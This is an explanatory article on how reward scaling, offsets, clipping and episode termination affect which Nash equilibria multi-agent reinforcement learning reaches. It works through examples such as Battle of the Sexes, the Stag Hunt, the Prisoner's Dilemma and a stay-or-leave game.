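# Do reward scaling and reward offsets change which equilibrium multi-agent AI training reaches?

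## Games, rewards and where scaling and offsets enter training

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. After acting, each agent receives a number, its reward, and over time it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. How good an action is for one agent depends on what the others do, which changes as they learn. Researchers therefore describe these systems with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that affect one another. In particular, they use the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per player, where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

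Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each of them, does not change the equilibria of a one-shot game. *Multiagent Systems*, a standard textbook (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009), remarks that adding 100 to every payoff of the Prisoner's Dilemma would not change the essence of the example. People who train agents routinely make such changes, often without thinking of them as changes to a game. The changes may still affect which equilibrium training reaches, because training starts from a particular point and moves at some speed, with some noise.

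A positive affine transformation replaces a payoff u with αu + c, where α > 0 is the scale and c is the offset. Agents have a common scale if α is the same for all of them, and per-agent scales if it differs.

### Payoffs, strategies and equilibria

A normal-form game consists of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players choose once, at the same time. Battle of the Sexes is a well-known example that can be solved by hand. Two people each choose between event A and event B for the evening. Player 1 prefers A and player 2 prefers B, but both would rather go to their less preferred event together than be apart. Osborne (2004), in *Nash Equilibrium*, uses the same payoffs under the name "Bach or Stravinsky?" and gives a business example in which two merging firms run different computer systems. Both firms gain from settling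 on one system, but each would prefer its own.

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

A player can also choose at random, using a mixed strategy that gives each action a probability. For example, a player could toss a fair coin to choose between A and B. The expected payoff of a pair of mixed strategies is the average payoff over the four cells, with each cell weighted by its probability. If both players toss fair coins, they both play A a quarter of the time and both play B a quarter of the time, so each expects 0.75.

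A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff when the other players' strategies are fixed. If player 2 chooses A with probability q, player 1 expects 2q from A and 1 − q from B, so A is the best response when q is above 1/3. For example, player 1 should choose A if player 2 is equally likely to choose A or B. If player 1 chooses A with probability p, player 2 expects p from A and 2(1 − p) from B, so A is player 2's best response only when p is above 2/3.

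In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. Both players choosing A, written (A, A), is a Nash equilibrium. Player 2 prefers (B, B), but switching to B alone would reduce their payoff from 1 to 0. By the same reasoning, (B, B) is also an equilibrium. Both equilibria are pure, because neither player randomises, and strict, because any player who deviates alone ends up worse off.

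There is a third equilibrium, in which both players mix. A player will randomise between two actions only if they give the same expected reward, because otherwise it would do better to drop the worse one. If player 2 chooses A with probability q, player 1 is indifferent when 2q = 1 − q, which gives q = 1/3. If player 1 chooses A with probability p, player 2 is indifferent when p = 2(1 − p), which gives p = 2/3. At this equilibrium the players choose different actions in five plays out of nine on average, and each expects a reward of 2/3, less than either would get at its less favoured pure equilibrium.

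In the mixed equilibrium, player 2's payoffs determine player 1's probability, and player 1's payoffs determine player 2's. Multiplying player 2's payoffs by ten, or adding five to all of them, still leaves player 2 indifferent at p = 2/3. This is consistent with the general theorem that Tewolde (2021) restates in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*.

### Games played over many steps

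Agents in training usually act many times in an environment that changes as they act. The standard model is the Markov game, which game theorists call a stochastic game. It adds a state, which describes the current situation, and a rule for how the agents' joint actions change that state. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes two changes from single-agent reinforcement learning. The environment takes an action from every agent instead of from just one, and it returns a reward for each agent.

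A small example has two states, open and closed. In the open state, the agents play Battle of the Sexes. If their actions match, the state stays open and they play again. A mismatch closes it permanently, and every later reward is 0.

A policy gives the probability that an agent chooses each action in each state. "Always choose A while the state is open" is a policy, and so is "choose A with probability 0.7 while it is open" (actions in the closed state have no effect). The return is the total reward an agent collects, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, if both agents always choose A, player 1's return is 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20 and player 2's is 10. If their first actions don't match, both returns are 0. A Nash equilibrium is defined as before, but with returns in place of payoffs, so no agent can raise its expected return by changing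 only its own policy.

The definition of an equilibrium does not cover how agents reach one. That depends on the learning rule, the procedure by which an agent changes its policy in response to rewards. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy in the direction that raises the expected return. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the return from each action and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. Both methods compute their updates from the numerical values of the rewards.

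### Where training changes the numbers

Developers rarely pass rewards to the learning rule unchanged. They set reward coefficients by hand, for example giving an agent 10 for reaching a goal and subtracting 0.01 at every step. The per-step penalty is an offset. Many training programs normalise returns or advantages (an advantage is how much better an action turned out than the agent's average) by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, both of which change as the agents learn. Some programs clip rewards, replacing values above 1 with 1 and values below −1 with −1. When nobody can write the reward as a formula, as with the quality of a written answer, developers fit a reward model to human or AI judgements. These judgements typically leave the model's zero point and unit arbitrary.

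When there are several agents, a program can apply any of these steps to all of them together or to each one separately. If it applies them separately, the agents can end up with different scales that nobody chose.

### Three questions behind the word "invariant"

Someone who calls training invariant to a change of reward could mean any of three things:

- The equilibrium set is the same as before.
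- Training selects the same member of that set.
- Training reaches an equilibrium, and stays there, just as it would have without the change.

A change can pass on one of these and fail on the next. Garrido-Merchán describes the underlying distinction as one between fixed points and trajectories. Game theory studies which strategies are consistent with one another, while reinforcement learning studies where a moving system goes. The answers can differ even when the payoff table is identical.

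The equilibrium set is the easiest to check because it depends only on the payoffs. In a one-shot game, positive affine transformations leave it unchanged. Clipping is not such a transformation and can change the set, as it does in Battle of the Sexes. Clipping that game's payoffs at 1 gives both players 1 for any match, so they no longer disagree about where to go. The two pure equilibria remain, but in the mixed one each player's probabilities change from 2/3 and 1/3 to 1/2 and 1/2.

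Equilibrium selection also depends on the learning rule. Suppose each player raises its probability of choosing A at a speed equal to the payoff advantage of A over B, given what the other player is currently doing (a negative advantage lowers the probability). If they start at p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, both find A better, and they end at (A, A). If they start at p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, both find B better, and they end at (B, B). If they start at p = q = 0.5, player 1 moves towards A and player 2 towards B at equal speeds. They approach the mixed equilibrium, where the slightest disturbance tips them towards one of the pure equilibria. Doubling player 1's payoffs leaves all three equilibria unchanged but changes which one the players reach from this start. Player 1 now moves twice as fast for any given q, so p passes 2/3 before q can fall to 1/3. A then becomes better for player 2 as well, and they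 end at (A, A).

The mixed equilibrium is fragile under other learning rules too. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) reviews earlier results showing that, under several standard classes of learning rules, an equilibrium reliably attracts nearby strategies if and only if it is strict. A mixed equilibrium is never strict, so in practice learning in Battle of the Sexes mostly selects either (A, A) or (B, B).

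Experiments on other small games also show that the equilibrium reached depends on the learning rule. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best if both go after a stag, but a hunter who tries it alone does worst, and catching a hare is safe. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary policy gradient from a grid of 441 starting points and found that 27.0% of them led to the stag equilibrium. In the same game, the share rose to 42.6% with a rule that also takes into account how an agent's behaviour shapes what its partner learns next. Garrido-Merchán analyses a Stag Hunt in which each player gets 4 if both hunt stag and 3 if both hunt hare, and the players keep revising their choices with a little randomness. He calculates that at the lowest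 noise level in the example, they spend 99.995% of their time at the hare equilibrium, which is worse for both.

More relevant to scaling, a transformation inside the learning rule can change which equilibrium is selected even when the game's payoffs stay the same. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, study agents that hold beliefs about each other's policies, test those beliefs against what they observe, and occasionally explore by discarding a belief that passed. Each agent has its own function that converts its expected return into a rate of exploration, and it explores less when it expects a higher return. Wang and Wu prove that, as exploration and testing errors become rare, play settles on approximate equilibria in which the lowest converted return across the agents is as high as possible. Lowering one agent's converted returns can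 shift selection towards equilibria that pay that agent more, because an agent with low converted returns is the most likely to disrupt the current equilibrium. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) studies the same kind of learning in one-shot games, where the players' sensitivity to their payoffs also governs the long-run outcome. Wang and Wu's theorem assumes a particular, rather patient kind of learner, so it doesn't predict the outcome of a typical deep-learning run.

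Training can fail to reach an equilibrium, or to stay at one, even when the game has only one. Rock-paper-scissors has a single equilibrium, in which each player chooses every move a third of the time. Garrido-Merchán simulates two players who start near it, the first choosing rock with probability 0.4, and who follow a common rule that gives more weight to moves with higher total payoffs so far. After two thousand steps, the pair is much further from the equilibrium than at the start, and the first player chooses rock with probability 0.138. Someone watching the win rate might miss this, because the curve stays flat as the two policies rotate together.

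*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) reports that seven decades of research have produced no computationally tractable learning process guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game from every starting point. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same point about popular deep-learning methods such as IPPO and IQL, in which each agent runs a single-agent algorithm (policy gradient and Q-learning respectively) and treats the other agents as part of its environment. So when such a method misses an equilibrium after rewards are rescaled, the rescaling may not be the cause, and the only way to tell is to compare the run with an unscaled one.

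Equilibrium selection can also affect whether training converges. Nash-Q is a learning rule that solves for an equilibrium at each state from its current value estimates, then uses the result to update them. If a state has several equilibria, small estimation errors can change which one it picks, and agents that pick different ones make each other's estimates diverge. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports results from grid-game experiments that Hu and Wellman published in 2003. Where the equilibrium values were unique, Nash-Q converged in every trial, while agents that ran Q-learning independently converged in 20%. In a game with three sets of equilibrium values, Nash-Q converged in 68 to 90% of trials.

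## What the invariance theorem says and where it stops

The invariance theorem holds for the same reason that Battle of the Sexes kept its mixed equilibrium when player 2's payoffs grew tenfold. A player's best responses depend only on how its own actions compare with one another, and many changes to the payoffs don't change those comparisons.

### The theorem and its proof

Take a one-shot game with any finite number of players and actions. Write uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for player i's payoff when it chooses aᵢ and the other players choose a₋ᵢ. Now replace every player's payoffs with

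uᵢ′(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = αᵢ·uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + cᵢ(a₋ᵢ), where αᵢ > 0.

According to the theorem, each player has the same best responses in the new game as in the old one, so the two games have the same Nash equilibria.

The proof starts with the other players' strategies fixed, whether pure or mixed. Each of player i's strategies then has a new expected payoff equal to αᵢ times its old one, plus the average of cᵢ over the others' actions. Player i cannot influence that average, so it adds the same amount to every strategy's payoff. Multiplying by a positive αᵢ also keeps the payoffs in the same order, so player i's best strategies do not change. This holds for every player and for all strategies of the others, so the new game has exactly the same equilibria as the old one. Tewolde writes out this proof for any number of players.

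The factor has to be positive, because a factor of zero would make all of a player's strategies equally good and a negative factor would turn its best strategy into its worst.

Under the theorem, each player can have its own scaling factor, and the offset can vary with what the opponents do. Tewolde gives an example with payoffs in dollars. Player 1's best responses stay the same if all her payoffs grow fivefold. They also stay the same if she receives an extra $10 whenever player 2 picks his third strategy, because her own choice doesn't affect whether she gets it.

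As a result, the equilibria of a game with two players and two actions each depend on only two numbers, one per player, even though the game has eight payoffs (Marris, Gemp and Piliouras, 2023, *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games*). In Battle of the Sexes, player 1 gains 2 by matching when player 2 chooses A, and gains 1 by matching when player 2 chooses B. Only the 2-to-1 ratio of these gains affects the equilibria, and it makes player 2 choose A with probability 1/3 in the mixed equilibrium.

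We can check the theorem on a less obvious case by multiplying player 1's payoffs by 10, then subtracting 5 when player 2 chooses A and adding 3 when player 2 chooses B. We also multiply player 2's payoffs by 2, then add 4 when player 1 chooses A and subtract 1 when player 1 chooses B.

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 15, 6 | 3, 4 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | −5, −1 | 13, 3 |

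(A, A) is still an equilibrium, since switching would lower player 1's payoff from 15 to −5 and player 2's from 6 to 4. (B, B) is also still an equilibrium, since switching would lower player 1's payoff from 13 to 3 and player 2's from 3 to −1. If player 2 chooses A with probability q, player 1 expects 3 + 12q from A and 13 − 18q from B, which are equal at q = 1/3. If player 1 chooses A with probability p, player 2 expects 7p − 1 from A and 3 + p from B, which are equal at p = 2/3. These are the same probabilities as before.

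The theorem also covers correlated equilibria, in which a mediator draws a joint action from a known distribution σ and privately tells each player its own part. For example, the mediator could toss a coin and send both players to A or both to B. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by replacing a recommended action aᵢ with some other action bᵢ, that is, if

Σ σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)·[uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≤ 0,

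where the sum runs over the others' actions. In the new game cᵢ cancels inside the bracket and αᵢ multiplies the whole sum, so the inequality holds exactly when it did before. Marris and colleagues use the same cancellation for coarse correlated equilibria, where players must decide whether to obey the mediator before they hear the recommendation. It works for approximate equilibria too, if the tolerance grows by the same factor αᵢ.

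### Changes that fall just outside the theorem

Each row of the next table starts from the original Battle of the Sexes and changes only player 1's payoffs.

| Change to player 1's payoffs | Pure equilibria | Player 2's probability of A in the mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| None | (A, A) and (B, B) | 1/3 |
| Square them | (A, A) and (B, B) | 1/5 |
| Clip them at 1 | (A, A) and (B, B) | 1/2 |
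| Add 0.5 whenever player 1 chooses B | (A, A) and (B, B) | 1/2 |
| Add 3 whenever player 1 chooses B | (B, B) only | No mixed equilibrium |
| Double them whenever player 2 chooses A | (A, A) and (B, B) | 1/5 |

Squaring turns payoffs of 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 1 and 4, which keeps them in the same order. This preserves pure equilibria, because they depend only on whether a player could get a higher payoff by switching. Mixed equilibria also depend on the size of the payoff differences. Squaring makes a match on A worth four times as much to player 1 as a match on B, instead of twice as much, so player 2 has to choose A less often to keep player 1 indifferent.

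If a game has only a mixed equilibrium, squaring the payoffs can replace that equilibrium with a different one. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 gets 3 if both choose heads, 1 if both choose tails and 0 otherwise, while player 2 gets 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. At the only equilibrium, player 2 chooses heads with probability 1/4. Squaring the payoffs changes this to 1/10. Squaring can also change the order of payoffs when some are negative, since it turns a penalty of −2 into a reward of 4.

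Clipping can't reverse the order of two payoffs, so it never removes a pure equilibrium. But it can create one by making two different payoffs equal. Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting always earns a player 1 more than cooperating, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. If the payoffs are clipped at 1, a player facing a cooperator gets 1 either way, so both cooperating becomes a second equilibrium. This equilibrium is fragile, because defecting is strictly better if there is any chance that the other player will defect.

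A bonus for choosing B directly changes how B compares with A. With a bonus of 3, B is better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, so (A, A) is no longer an equilibrium. Developers make this kind of change when they penalize some actions and not others, such as moving but not waiting. In a one-shot game, an equal penalty on every action leaves the equilibria unchanged (per-step penalties in longer games are a separate matter).

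The last row of the table shows that a scale that varies with the opponents' actions can change the equilibrium, although an offset that varies this way cannot. Marris and colleagues prove that such a scale leaves a player's best responses to pure actions unchanged but shifts the mixed equilibria in a predictable way. Each action's new probability is its old one divided by the factor attached to that action, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here, player 2's probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 become 1/6 and 2/3, which rescale to 1/5 and 4/5.

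### Why only affine changes always work

Tewolde also proves a converse to the theorem. It covers transformations in which a player's new payoff at an outcome is a function of that player's old payoff at the same outcome. The function can differ between outcomes and can have jumps. Any such transformation that preserves the equilibrium set of every game with a given number of players and actions must have the form αᵢ·uᵢ + cᵢ(a₋ᵢ).

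The proof rules out any other form of transformation by applying it to specially chosen games. If all players get the same fixed payoff at every outcome, every set of strategies is an equilibrium. To preserve this, the transformation must not favour any of a player's own actions over the others. Now suppose that everyone except player 1 gets zero at every outcome. Any strategy is a best response for the other players, so the equilibria are exactly the sets of strategies in which player 1 plays a best response. A transformation that preserves equilibria must therefore preserve best responses.

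Finally, suppose an opponent tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, and player 1's first action gives a higher payoff than its second on heads and a lower one on tails. The first action is a best response exactly when the gain on heads is at least as large as the loss on tails. To preserve all comparisons like this one, the transformation must map equal gaps between payoffs to equal gaps. Squaring fails because it turns the equal gaps between 0, 1 and 2 into gaps of 1 and 3. An increasing function that maps equal gaps to equal gaps is a straight line, and the same comparison shows that its slope is the same for every action of the opponents.

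### Why some games survive other changes

The converse applies only to transformations that must work for every game, so a particular game may keep its equilibria under some other change. A 2024 version of the paper, which Tewolde wrote with Vincent Conitzer, gives the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above, except that player 2's payoff for defecting against a cooperator drops from 3 to 1. Player 2's best response to cooperation is now to cooperate. But player 1 still defects whatever player 2 does, so both defecting is still the only equilibrium.

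A change that is not affine can also leave all of a player's best responses the same. The next example, which Tewolde takes from a 1996 paper by Liu, shows one player's payoffs for three actions against an opponent who plays left or right. We interpret the three actions as levels of effort.

| | Left, before | Right, before | Left, after | Right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low effort** | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
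| **Medium effort** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **High effort** | 0 | 6 | 2 | 5 |

Both before and after the change, low effort is best if the opponent plays left with probability above 2/3, high effort is best if that probability is below 1/3, and medium effort is best in between. But no single scaling factor converts the old payoff differences into the new ones. Going from low to medium effort changes the payoff by −2 against left and +4 against right in both versions, which requires a factor of 1. Going from medium to high effort changes it by −4 and +2 before the change but −2 and +1 after, which requires a factor of 1/2.

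Morris and Ui (2003), in *Best Response Equivalence*, explain when this can happen. Only comparisons between actions that can tie for best matter. Low and medium effort tie when the opponent plays left with probability 2/3, and medium and high effort tie at 1/3, but low and high effort never tie for best. They prove that, for almost all games, two games have the same best responses exactly when the same pairs of actions can tie for best in both games and the payoff gap between the actions in each such pair differs only by a positive factor. The factor can differ between pairs. This leaves room for non-affine changes whenever a player has more than two actions in a natural order with diminishing returns, as with effort here.

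Morris and Ui also consider a stricter requirement, that a player must rank any two actions the same way in both games, whatever the player believes about the opponents. This would rule out the change in the effort example. For almost all games in which no action is always worse than another, only the changes in the invariance theorem meet the requirement.

In Battle of the Sexes, even the weaker requirement allows only changes of the form in the theorem. Each player has only two actions, and both give the same expected reward at the mixed equilibrium. To keep player 1 indifferent when player 2 chooses A with probability 1/3, a change has to preserve the 2 to 1 ratio between player 1's gains from matching on A and on B. If it also keeps (A, A) as an equilibrium, it has the theorem's form.

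Checking whether a non-affine change has altered the equilibria is easy in games this small but can be very hard in large ones. Tewolde cites a 2008 proof by Ye Du that deciding whether two two-player games have the same Nash equilibria is co-NP-hard, so no efficient method works in general unless P = NP. Checking whether one game is an affine transformation of another only requires solving a system of linear equations.

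### Welfare and conflicts of interest

Two games can have the same equilibria even though the players fare very differently in them. The next table shows the same Prisoner's Dilemma and two games that differ from it only by offsets that depend on the opponent's action.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Zero-sum version | Common-interest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
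| **Only player 2 defects** | 0, 3 | −1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Only player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| **Both defect** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The zero-sum version subtracts 2 from a player's payoff when the opponent cooperates and 1 when the opponent defects. The common-interest version subtracts 2 when the opponent cooperates and adds 1 when the opponent defects. In all three games a player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is worse for both players than mutual cooperation. In the zero-sum version the players' interests are directly opposed, and in the common-interest version mutual defection is the best outcome for both. We therefore can't tell from the equilibrium set alone whether the agents are in conflict or whether the equilibrium is good for them.

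*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) uses "nonstrategic" for the part of a payoff that depends only on the opponents' actions. Changing this part does not change the Nash or correlated equilibria, but it can change which outcomes are efficient. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. The transformed Battle of the Sexes above is another example, since both players get more at (A, A) than at (B, B) and so no longer disagree about where to go.

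If each player's offset is a constant, every player still ranks the outcomes as before, and efficient outcomes stay efficient. Total welfare can still change. In the original Battle of the Sexes, the payoffs add up to 3 at both pure equilibria. Multiplying player 1's payoffs by 10 raises the total to 21 at (A, A) but only to 12 at (B, B). Rescaling can also change whether a statement such as "player 1 gains more than player 2 loses" is true, because the statement assumes that the two players' payoffs are in the same unit. This matters for training methods that add up or compare the agents' rewards.

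### Zero-sum and common-interest games after rescaling

Researchers often classify games by how the players' payoffs relate to each other, and rescaling one player's payoffs can hide that relation. In a zero-sum game, the two players' payoffs add up to zero at every outcome. In Matching Pennies, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets −1 if their coins match, and the reverse if they don't. Multiplying player 1's payoffs by 10 and adding 5 gives 15 and −1 for a match and −5 and 1 for a mismatch, which no longer add up to the same number. The forum post *zero sum is a misnomer* describes a property that survives such a change. If we plot each outcome as a point, with one player's payoff on each axis, all the points lie on a line that slopes downwards.

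A two-player game is strictly competitive if no change of mixed strategies can help one player without hurting the other. *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, by Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, proves that every such game can be obtained from a zero-sum game by multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive factor and adding a constant. Textbooks had previously stated this without proof.

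Offsets that vary with the opponent's action can turn even some games that are not strictly competitive into zero-sum games with the same equilibria. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not strictly competitive, since both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but it has the same equilibrium as the zero-sum version in the table. This is useful because zero-sum games can be solved efficiently. Tewolde notes that a program can check in polynomial time whether an affine transformation makes a two-player game zero-sum and, if so, solve the zero-sum game to find an equilibrium of the original.

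In a common-interest game, all players receive the same payoff f at every outcome, as when a team of robots shares one reward. If a program rescales the players' payoffs separately and adds offsets that depend on the opponents' actions, the result is a weighted potential game. In general, a game is a weighted potential game if there are a function f of the joint action and a positive weight wᵢ for each player such that

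uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = wᵢ·[f(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − f(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)]

for any two actions aᵢ and bᵢ of player i. In words, when one player switches and the others don't, its payoff changes by wᵢ times the change in f. If all the weights are 1, it is simply a potential game. Morris and Ui point out that weighted potential games are exactly the games that the invariance theorem's transformations can produce from common-interest games.

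Battle of the Sexes is a potential game, even though its players disagree about which equilibrium is better. One suitable f is 2 at (A, A) and (B, B), 1 when each player goes to their own favourite event, and 0 when each goes to the other's favourite. For example, if player 1 switches from B to A while player 2 is at A, player 1's payoff and f both rise from 0 to 2. Multiplying player 1's payoffs by 10 gives a weighted potential game with the same f and weights of 10 and 1.

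If players learn by taking turns and each switches strategy only when that raises its own payoff, every switch also raises f. There are finitely many outcomes, so the players must eventually stop, and they stop at a pure equilibrium. Scaling each player's payoffs by a different positive factor doesn't affect this argument because it doesn't change which switches are improvements.

More generally, a learning rule that uses payoffs only to find best responses behaves the same after any of the theorem's transformations. One example is fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to how often the others have chosen each action so far. With the same starting point and tie-breaking rule, it follows the same path. The agents described earlier also respond to the size of the payoff advantage, moving faster when it is larger, so doubling player 1's payoffs could change where they end up.

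## Does the theorem hold in games played over time?

The invariance theorem also holds in Markov games if we treat an agent's whole policy as its strategy and its expected return as its payoff. A change to the rewards then preserves the equilibria if it multiplies each agent's return by a positive factor and adds an amount that the agent's own policy cannot affect. But developers change the reward at each step, and the effect on the return can depend on how long the episode lasts, which states the agents pass through and how they react to one another.

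### Scaling and shifting the reward at every step

Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by a positive constant α multiplies its discounted return by α under every joint policy, because every term in the sum is multiplied by α. The agent's best responses therefore don't change. The set of equilibria stays the same, even if each agent has its own positive factor.

The scaling factor must be the same in every state and at every step. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 3 now or wait one step for a reward of 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 3.6, so the agent should wait. If the program halves only the later reward, waiting is worth 1.8 and the agent should take the 3.

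Adding c to every reward raises the return from an episode of L steps by

c + γc + γ²c + … + γᴸ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᴸ)/(1 − γ).

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step changes an agent's total reward by an amount that depends on the episode length L. If every episode has the same length, this amount is the same for every joint policy, so the equilibria don't change. The same is true of games that never end, where the amount is c/(1 − γ) for discount factor γ, and of games that end at random with a probability the agents can't influence. But if the agents' actions affect L, the offset gives them an incentive to prolong episodes when c is positive and to shorten them when it is negative.

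### A game that ends when someone leaves

Two agents each choose Stay or Leave at every step. If both stay, they get 0 and choose again. If either leaves, both get 1 and the episode ends. The discount factor is 0.9.

An agent whose partner always stays gets 1 by leaving at the first step, 0.9 by leaving at the second and 0 by never leaving, so it is not an equilibrium for both agents to stay forever. In every equilibrium, at least one agent is certain to leave at the first step, because waiting only shrinks the reward.

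Adding c to the reward at every step, including the last, makes leaving at once worth 1 + c and staying forever worth 10c. Leaving later gives a return between the two. Both agents staying forever is therefore an equilibrium when 10c ≥ 1 + c, or c ≥ 1/9. The next table gives one agent's return when its partner always stays.

| Offset c | Stay forever | Leave at once | Leave at once, if c continues after the end |
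|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.5 |
| 1/9 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 2.11 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 | 3 |

Both agents leaving at once is an equilibrium whatever the offset, because neither can prolong an episode that the other is ending. With an offset of 0.2, the game therefore has one equilibrium in which it ends immediately and another in which it never ends. The offset also removes the original equilibria in which one agent leaves while the other stays, because the agent who leaves would now do better to stay.

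The equilibria change because the program does not add the constant c to every reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines a terminal state as one that leads only to itself and always gives a reward of 0. A program that stops when the episode ends never records those zeros, so it never adds c to them. If the program keeps giving c forever after the end, then for any c, leaving is worth 1 + 10c, which is 1 more than staying forever. Adding an extra 9c to the last step's reward has the same effect.

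A negative offset can destroy an equilibrium in the same way. In the repeated Battle of the Sexes from the first section, any mismatch closes the game for good. If both agents always choose A, player 2's return is 10, and a penalty of 2 per step reduces it to −10. If the program stops at the first mismatch, player 2 can choose B immediately and get −2, so always choosing A is no longer an equilibrium. If the penalty continues while the game is closed, choosing B immediately gives player 2 a return of −20, so always choosing A remains an equilibrium.

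### Termination in earlier research

Researchers had already identified this problem with single agents. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that moves on a grid and gets a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward turns the −1 into +1, so the best policy is then to avoid the goal.

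*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports the same effect in imitation learning. In the methods it studies, the reward comes from a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell the agent's behaviour from an expert's. One common reward formula gives only positive values, so an agent can gain by prolonging the episode, while another gives only negative values, so an agent can gain by ending it early.

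In one of their examples, the expert goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal. An agent can instead go back from the second state to the first and repeat the trip before finishing. With their reward values and a discount factor of 0.99, this detour has a return of about 1.06 and the expert's route about 0.77, so the agent gets a higher return by not imitating the expert.

A third formula can give positive or negative rewards, but the discriminator easily identifies an untrained agent, so early rewards tend to be negative. In effect, training starts with an unintended negative offset. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents commonly learn to end episodes early as a result.

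They solve this by learning a reward for the state after the episode ends as well. They also tried adding that state's value to the last reward as a lump sum, which is mathematically equivalent but made training much less stable.

Rewards fitted to human preferences can have the same problem, because the preferences may not determine the constant. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), Knox and colleagues also recommend treating the episode as continuing after it ends, with a reward of 0 at every further step. They suggest that this problem may partly explain why researchers who learn rewards from preferences often give all episodes the same length.

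With several agents, a fixed episode length may not be enough, because one agent can drop out while the others continue. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Teng and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of a robot whose battery runs out and a character who dies in a team video game. If a program adds a positive offset only to the rewards of active agents, each agent gains by surviving, even when sacrificing itself would help the team.

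Programs usually put an inactive agent in a placeholder state until the whole group finishes, and they could keep adding the offset to its reward during that time. Cohen and colleagues argue against placeholder states because these states slow learning and waste memory. In their alternative, the network that estimates the team's return takes input only from active agents, but an agent still gets credit for rewards the team receives after that agent becomes inactive. Those rewards would include any offset in the team's shared reward.

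### Offsets that depend on what opponents do

In a one-shot game, an offset can depend on the opponents' actions because a player has no influence over those actions. In a repeated game, opponents can see what a player did and respond, so the player influences their later actions.

Suppose two players repeat a Prisoner's Dilemma forever. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player using the grim trigger strategy cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever.

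If both players use grim trigger, a player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 once, then 1 instead of 3 at every later step. The immediate gain is 2 and the later losses are worth 2γ/(1 − γ) in total, so defecting brings no net gain when γ is at least 1/2. Garrido-Merchán gives the general threshold as (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection.

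If each player also receives a bonus of 2 whenever the other cooperates, the one-shot game keeps the same equilibrium, and defecting still gains 2 at first (7 instead of 5). But the defector now loses 4 at each later step (1 instead of 5), so the threshold for γ falls to 1/3. For example, at γ = 0.4, the bonus raises the value of cooperating from 5 to 8.33 and the value of defecting from 5.67 to 7.67, so mutual grim trigger becomes an equilibrium.

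Multiplying a player's payoffs by α and adding a constant leaves the threshold at 1/2, because the constant cancels in each difference and α cancels in the ratio.

The size of the shift depends on how players punish defection. In tit-for-tat, a player starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last action. Garrido-Merchán calculates that two such players are in equilibrium only if γ is at least 2/3, since a less patient player would do better by alternating between defection and cooperation. By the same calculation, the bonus lowers this threshold to 2/5.

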